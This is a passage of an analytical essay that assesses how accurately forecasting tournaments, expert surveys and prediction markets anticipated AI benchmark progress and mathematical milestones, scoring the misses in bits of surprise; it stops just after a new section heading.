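In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Later forecasters returned to two of these benchmarks: MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The 60 to 70 participants competed for small prizes, which averaged about $20 per person for each year's question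 on each benchmark.

The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, so they had given scores that high less than a 5% chance, or more than 4.3 bits of surprise each. The MATH result was probably far more surprising than that, because the forecasters had thought even a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra.

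The new MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on technical writing. Google published it the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Hypermind's website also limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have made the intervals too narrow. But Steinhardt had separately paid an experienced team, Samotsvety, for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

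The other two benchmarks were less surprising. The score on a video recognition test was 75.3%, slightly above the forecast of 73.0%. On a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate interference, the score was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

Steinhardt admitted that he had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters had. In July 2022 he published his own predictions for the following June, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. This table compares them with Hypermind's medians at the time and with a straight line through past scores:

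| Benchmark | Hypermind | Steinhardt | Straight line | Result, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 85.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 89% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt gave an 80% chance to a MATH score between 55% and 90%, and a 50% chance to an MMLU score between 77% and 89%. Both results fell inside those ranges. Metaculus made similar predictions, which Steinhardt judged slightly better than his own. Hypermind's range for MATH also contained the result, but its MMLU forecast was far too low for the second year in a row, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

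Straight-line extrapolation did better than Steinhardt on MMLU and much worse on MATH. The MATH record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, but almost all of that rise came from Minerva's single jump. Steinhardt had noticed that on other benchmarks, a huge early gain was usually followed by slower ones. He assumed that progress would be 60% as fast as before and got 71%, which was only 1.4 points too high. He then raised his median to 73% to bring it closer to the Metaculus median of 74%.

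He thought experts did better in the second year partly because they were making formal predictions instead of casual remarks, and partly because experts who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right. Two questions are too few to tell how much anyone had learned.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted threats to humanity and shorter-term developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast alone, discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then joined groups that mixed the two. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers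 rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities for four AI outcomes. They concern MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts) and an IMO gold medal by 2025. Surprisal makes them easier to compare:

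| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprisal (bits) | Domain experts | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |

For the three benchmarks, the percentages are best understood as tail probabilities, meaning the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. The gold medal surprised both groups most. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance, close to Christiano's 8% in his bet with Yudkowsky. The QuALITY result hardly surprised the experts.

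The superforecasters had started out even lower on MATH. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time of that stage. Steinhardt suggested that they may have run out of time to account for Minerva, but he still thought the forecast showed poor intuitions about AI. They raised their forecast later in the tournament, but it was still too low.

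Many of the other questions were about a quantity, such as a price. Standardised absolute error makes forecast errors on these questions comparable but ignores their direction, so a technology that does much worse than forecasters expected can rank as high as one that does much better.

The tournament had surprises of both kinds. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as high, and the experts' was 60 times as high.

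The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI, although the experts in the two fields were mostly different people. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

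### Four outcomes with a shared cause

The table's totals are 15 bits for the superforecasters and 9 bits for the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters would have given all of them together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500. But the outcomes are closely related. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of it with further training set the record on MATH. Minerva had also scored much higher than earlier models on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. A forecaster who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all four questions.

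Suppose that a superforecaster thought there was a 10% chance of rapid progress in language models and gave these probabilities in each case. The numbers in the last two columns are invented, but they are consistent with the real averages:

| Outcome | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 70% | 2.6% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 60% | 1.3% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 80% | 13.4% |
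| IMO gold | 2.3% | 20% | 0.3% |

The chance of all four is now about 1 in 150, almost all of it from 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.20. That is 7.2 bits of surprise, less than half the earlier total, even though none of the four overall forecasts has changed. The largest part of the surprise is that progress was rapid. Given rapid progress, the benchmark scores were likely, and only the gold medal is still fairly surprising.

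In the extreme case, AI wins gold only if it also reaches the other three scores. The joint surprise then equals the surprise of the gold medal alone, which is 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts.

This also affects how much evidence the tournament provides about which group understands AI better. If the questions are treated as independent, the outcomes were about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If they are treated as correlated as strongly as possible, the ratio falls to about four. The tournament didn't collect probabilities for the outcomes happening together, so the right ratio is unknown.

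The forecasters weren't independent either. The XPT also asked about the most expensive AI training run in 2030, and both groups gave medians of about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra thought in 2023 that the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on her post pointed out that the experts had started with much higher estimates than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion. Another suspected that superforecasters had learned to defer to each other. Discussion can spread one person's mistake through a group, and forecasters who underestimate AI spending will tend to underestimate AI performance on many benchmarks at once.

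### People against simple rules

Participants in the XPT were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But over the 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two mechanical forecasts, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both mechanical forecasts.

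One person's surprise is weak evidence of a jump if that person usually predicts no better than a rule that ignores the news, because the surprise may only reflect a bad forecast. A group's median forecast is a better standard. The median XPT forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

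The no-change rule does much worse on AI, however. The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, which was too low, but a no-change forecast from mid-2022 would have been 50.3%, about 30 points further off. For the Olympiad, a no-change forecast would have ruled out an AI gold, which was worse than even the superforecasters' 2.3% chance.

Trend extrapolation is harder to judge on AI questions. Extending Steinhardt's MATH line would give a score above 100% by the end of 2023. Someone who capped the line at 100% by hand might have come closer to the 2024 result than the experts did. For the gold medal, there was hardly any trend to extend. So the finding that people don't beat simple rules doesn't hold for the no-change rule on these AI questions, and it may or may not hold for trend extrapolation.

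AI systems now provide another kind of mechanical forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes one that scored slightly better than the median superforecaster on two rounds of questions. But the system's developers ran that test after the questions had resolved, and some of its web searches could have revealed later information. Comparing forecasts made before the questions resolved would be fairer.

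### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes guides to AI progress, asked people to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. It recruited 421 respondents, mostly through social media and its newsletter, and published a leaderboard. Epoch AI reports that 73% of them said they had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The respondents were probably more confident of rapid AI progress than almost any other group.

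The table shows their median forecasts. RE-Bench tests AI systems on machine-learning research, FrontierMath on very hard mathematics problems, OSWorld on using ordinary computer programs, and SWE-bench Verified on real programming tasks. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a strong human solution.

| Question | Latest value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
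| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that two newer, untested models might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the leaderboard answered before o3 and 275 answered after it. The median therefore combines forecasts of a twentyfold rise with forecasts made when the score only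 had to nearly double.

Even so, the group's median forecast was closer to the result than the no-change rule was on all five capability benchmarks, including when o3's higher scores are used as the starting point. On public concern, the no-change rule was much more accurate than the respondents.

Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some had not extrapolated existing trends. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. They may have misjudged what companies would report even if they were right about what AI could do. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, people expected companies to push scores almost to the maximum because many advertise their results on it. Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

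Revenue was the largest miss. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had expected the same percentage growth from the correct figure, they would have predicted about $21.8 billion, which would have removed around 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

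The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Together these outcomes carry 3.1 bits of surprise, only slightly more than the 2.8 bits the forecasters should have expected. Still, Epoch AI thinks people underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology, so the 30% forecast may have been too low.

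### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and underestimated revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that this was the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. Her 2026 forecasts included METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete half the time. The record was then just under five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours.

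Extending the trend since 2019 would have given a little under 20 hours, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She had raised her forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, but by early March she thought that was clearly too low.

Other forecasters made the same kind of error. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked its expert panel and other groups how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Every group's median forecast was between 3 and 4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had roughly reached that range by 8 May, before the survey closed.

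Cotra also listed ten tasks in five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of the five easier tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how things stood in mid-August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
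| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour game: probably done | Make an excellent, much longer game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |

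The last entry was in dispute because AI had found proofs for more than a dozen open questions, but some people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics and considered the forecast beaten in spirit.

She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of successes doesn't clearly support this. Her probabilities implied about five by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrived at a steady rate, and the table has three or four. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, but logistics and video were about on schedule. The two completed mathematics tasks have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence of faster progress in general than two successes in unrelated areas would be.

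Some forecasts will remain open until the end of December. Cotra expected the three companies' combined yearly revenue rate to reach $110 billion, with a 60% chance that it would be between $60 billion and $300 billion. In February, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market about the hardest part of FrontierMath, gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. Such a score would be 4.6 bits of surprise.

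### Whether forecasters always underestimate AI

The MATH contest and the XPT are the best evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress. Generalist forecasters in both badly underestimated how well language models would perform, as did the experts in the XPT. But both exercises asked about MATH and MMLU, and many of the forecasts date from 2022, just before language models improved rapidly, so these misses are closer to one large error than to a long series of separate ones.

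Later forecasts have missed in both directions. Steinhardt's MATH forecast for 2023 was slightly too high and his MMLU forecast was too low. The 2025 survey's forecasts were too low on four of five benchmarks, but two of those misses were tiny. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four of five would be too low 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a bias toward low forecasts.

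Some individuals have expected far too much progress. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved mathematics problems, in 2025, but none did. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year was mostly false.

The same people can also overestimate AI progress and later underestimate it, which doesn't fit a fixed habit of underestimating AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, expected faster progress on RE-Bench in 2025 than happened. A few months later, the group wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high, and her time-horizon forecast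 for 2026 was too low.

The 2025 forecasts came from different people than the XPT's, so their better results don't establish that forecasters in general have learned from their mistakes. The XPT recruited experts on several kinds of threat and superforecasters with no special knowledge of AI. AI Digest's respondents had chosen to follow AI closely, and most expected it to advance very quickly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how well calibrated its forecasters are. To find out whether forecasters are improving, someone would have to ask the same people similar questions every year.

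## How expert surveys did on AI milestones

People who enter a forecasting tournament usually want to forecast, while organisers of expert surveys contact people with relevant expertise, whatever their forecasting record. Survey respondents usually answer quickly, and nobody scores their forecasts, so they get no extra reward for care. AI Impacts' 2016 survey took about 12 minutes, and its 2023 survey took about 16 and paid a flat $50. Participants in the XPT, a forecasting tournament, spent dozens of hours.

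A result that contradicts a survey's median forecast may therefore contradict little more than respondents' first guesses. But surveys reach many researchers who would never enter a forecasting tournament, and AI Impacts has repeated its questions, so its surveys also show how the field's expectations changed.

### The 2016 task forecasts

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey listed 32 tasks, but each person saw only four, so as few as 24 people judged some tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year, even if no lab wanted to. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the date at which the average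 reached 50%.

Here are five of the tasks:

| Task | Date for an even chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Late |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | Mid-2024 | Early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | Early 2026 | Early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Probably about 25 years early |
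| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Arguably reached in 2026 |

The first three outcomes follow from Levermore's (2023) review, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He judged that AI had progressed faster than the experts predicted in text generation and coding, and more slowly in robotics and game playing. The Putnam entry is inferred from AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where it won gold in 2025 and solved the hardest problem in 2026.

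Levermore's count of all 32 tasks is a fairer test of the experts' forecasts than the two mathematics tasks. Those two look like enormous surprises, but any task that the experts dated after 2040 and AI has already achieved must be early. Levermore judged that ten of the 32 tasks had become feasible by February 2023, and the experts' probabilities implied about nine by then. If the tasks were independent, any number from 5 to 13 would have been unsurprising given those probabilities. So these experts were not surprised overall, even though forecasters in the MATH contest and the XPT badly underestimated language models at about the same time.

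Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. Making all their dates 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. When Levermore shuffled the dates randomly among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31, which suggests the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first.

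The score is good but not impressive. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that turned out to be feasible, would have scored 0.21, although nobody knew that share in 2016. Levermore's method was also rough. He counted only public achievements. If experts gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he treated its chance after five and a half years as 10%. He scored only people who had been asked for dates. The others gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the first of those forecasts did not come due until mid-2026.

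### How the date for human-level AI moved

The surveys also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents forecast the full automation of labour, when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, whether or not employers adopted the machines.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the three surveys:

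| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median date for machines to outperform people at every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. None of these forecasts has resolved, but such a large revision is a sign of surprise, because experts who had expected the year's events would have had little reason to change their dates.

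But respondents changed their forecasts for nearer tasks much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. If researchers had concluded that all AI progress would take about a third less time, a task they had expected in ten years would have moved about three years earlier, so they seem to have changed their minds more about the distant goal than about the nearer tasks.

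The 2023 survey was about four times as large as the 2022 survey, with 2,778 respondents, or 15% of the people contacted. It covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two answered very similarly to the others, so the wider sample probably didn't cause the shift. The occupation dates are less reliable. They moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, and only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

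The sample also underrepresented industry researchers, who are the most likely to know about unreleased models. They were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

A different team surveyed 296 researchers in 2019. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, whereas respondents in 2016 had said 2059. The original 2016 paper gives 2049 for the earlier forecast, so the expected date moved up by either 15 or 25 years. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* warns that the 2019 team reworded many questions, which makes much of its data hard to compare with the other surveys.

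### How wording moves the dates

Small changes in a question can move the answer by decades. AI Impacts asked roughly half the respondents to name a year, such as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. It asked the rest for a probability, such as the chance that this would happen within 40 years. Both answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so the two groups should roughly agree.

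Expert forecasts of high-level machine intelligence depended on how the question was asked. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, one group estimated how many years it would take to reach an even chance, and their median answer was 40. A second group estimated the probability within 40 years, and their median answer was only 30%. In the 2023 survey, the two versions of the question put the even chance at 2040 and 2057. The researchers don't know which version gives better forecasts, so they weight the two equally, which produces the published date of 2047.

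The effect of asking for a probability instead of a year varies between tasks. People asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a song good enough for the American top 40 said in 10 years, but people asked for the chance of this within 10 years said 27.5%. Levermore checked ten tasks and found that asking for a probability produced a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

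Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. In 2016, the median estimate for an even chance of automation was 40 years for all tasks and 90 for all occupations. Among people who gave probabilities for 20 years ahead, the median was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations. Yet a machine that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every job, so full automation of jobs shouldn't come much later. Respondents even put the automation of AI researchers at 50 years, ten years later than their estimate for all tasks.

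Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations, none of them established. People answering about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would adopt the machines. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption.

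The same event can therefore be early or late compared with forecasts from the same survey. Suppose machines become better and cheaper than people at every task, and therefore every occupation, in 2050:

| Question in the 2023 survey | Date for an even chance | Event in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, asked for a year | 2040 | 10 years late |
| Every task, asked for a probability | 2057 | 7 years early |
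| Every task, both versions combined | 2047 | 3 years late |
| Every occupation, both versions combined | 2116 | 66 years early |

Surprisal also depends on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. If AI automated all human work within 20 years of the 2016 survey, the surprisal would be 3.3 bits based on the 10% chance respondents gave for tasks, but 13.3 bits based on the 0.01% they gave for occupations.

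Forecasts also depend on how the milestone is defined. Earlier surveys had put something like human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, while the estimate from the most similar question in 2016 was 2057. AI Impacts thought the 2016 question's stricter definition was part of the reason. An earlier survey had asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical human, which is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, as the 2016 definition required.

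Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates if the wording stays the same. In 2023, even the version of the question that produced later dates gave 2057, three years earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 2060. The shift towards earlier dates therefore doesn't depend on which version is better.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, started a panel in June 2025 that combines features of a survey and a tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds. The panel includes 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

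The organisers choose experts for their prominence, as survey organisers do. But they ask the same people for forecasts every month, set resolution rules in advance and give prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each round of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

Respondents were less likely than invitees to work at a top AI lab (8% against 18%) and more likely to have ties to effective altruism (28% against 14%), a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and their main results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as differences in what people at the same lab knew.

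On many questions, each person gave a range as well as a median. This allowed Murphy and colleagues to separate people's doubts about their own forecasts from their disagreements with one another:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between forecasters' averages

The first part accounted for 49% of the total and the second for 51%. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, but a quarter of experts expected 9% or less and another quarter expected 30% or more. A result of 30% would therefore be well above the median but no higher than a quarter of the panel had predicted. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups.

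### The Millennium Prize forecast

In its second round, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Estimates from the middle half of the experts ranged from 10% to 50% for 2030, and from 30% to 81% for 2040.

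In November 2026, 17 months after the panel began, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The median expert had given such an event a 20% chance by 2030, and therefore no more than 20% by 2026, so the surprise was at least 2.3 bits. For the most doubtful quarter of experts, it was at least 3.3 bits. Another quarter had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, so they had less reason to be surprised that it happened, though they might have expected it later than 2026.

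AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 had been even less optimistic. They expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematics problem of this kind. But they were asked about AI solving one without further human input, while the panel's question also counts solutions that AI substantially helped to produce. This difference in wording may explain part of the gap.

### What changed by spring 2026

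In the eighth round, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the organisers repeated a question from the first round about AI's effect on society by 2040. People gave probabilities for levels on a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These figures include only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so the change can't be due to different people joining the panel. 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century"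 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

The panel's short-term forecasts fared worse. In late 2025 the organisers asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, nearly five years early. But a commenter pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15. The previous leaders had each solved only one, though together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, two lucky answers would have added 13 percentage points.

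In spring 2026 the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. By the end of the survey, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. If task length doubled every 131 days, as METR had estimated for a 50% success rate, the remaining 1.4 doublings would take about six months. The experts were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown, or they had not followed the trend closely.

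In the same round, experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI here meant AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on most non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave only an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, so someone with both medians would give it a 40% chance by 2050 and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

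### A share of people reported as a probability

The panel's organisers misreported one of their early results. The first version of their paper stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer. The experts had instead been asked to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", over "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of progress in 2030.

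titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why this matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 85% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is then:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

The organisers scored answers by squaring the error, which makes 35% the best answer. If they had scored the size of the error without squaring it, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case. Neither answer equals the 23% chance the expert gives to rapid progress. That chance can't be calculated from the expert's answer without knowing how reliable the expert thinks the panel is. Someone certain that progress won't be rapid could still predict that 23% of the panel will say it was.

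It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The descriptions of the three scenarios took up more than three pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Another critic objected that even the "slow" scenario included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Reading that scenario first may have made faster progress seem more plausible.

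The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording and now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel's future opinion on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, while anyone can count the panel's answers and score the forecasts. It also argued that the mistake did not affect the paper's main findings, and titotal agreed that one faulty question doesn't invalidate the rest. To fix the question, titotal proposes asking people directly for the probability of rapid progress and, separately, what they expect the panel to say. The second answer could be scored, and the first would show how surprised they should be if rapid progress happens.

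## How surprise depends on who forecast, when and with what knowledge

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own check finished the next day without errors.

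Forecasts of this event differed by decades. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that Metaculus's central estimate was 2035 only days before the announcement, and that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July. In November 2025, on a question covering all the unsolved Millennium problems, 21 Metaculus forecasters had predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in December 2059.

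Other forecasters had come much closer. Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, who founded the AI mathematics company Harmonic, discussed the Riemann hypothesis in a 2024 podcast, and the repost *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* gives their date for it as 2029. In February 2026, a prediction market with very few traders, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, gave about a 25% chance of a proof, with most of that probability on humans and AI working together. For those traders, a proof by the deadline had a surprisal of only 2 bits.

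A forecaster who ignored AI altogether could have used the history of mathematics. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that mathematicians settle about half of the open ones in a century. The chance of a proof in any period of 40 days is then:

1 − 2^(−(40/365)/100) = 0.08%

Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a Claude model gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and wrote that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Its estimate was slightly below the historical rate, as if AI had made no difference. At that probability, the proof has a surprisal of 11 bits.

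In Claude's later assessment, its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence. People are much more likely to ask whether a proof will appear within a few weeks if they have just heard of one. If a proof made them 100 times as likely to ask, Bayes' rule would raise a probability of 0.05% to about 5%.

Auffinger (2026) took the opposite attitude in September, writing in *Open problems, open mathematics* that nobody could predict where mathematics would be in two years, "or even three months". A forecaster who took this seriously would have given early dates a substantial probability and been less surprised in November, but would have scored worse than Claude if nothing had happened.

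### Stale forecasts

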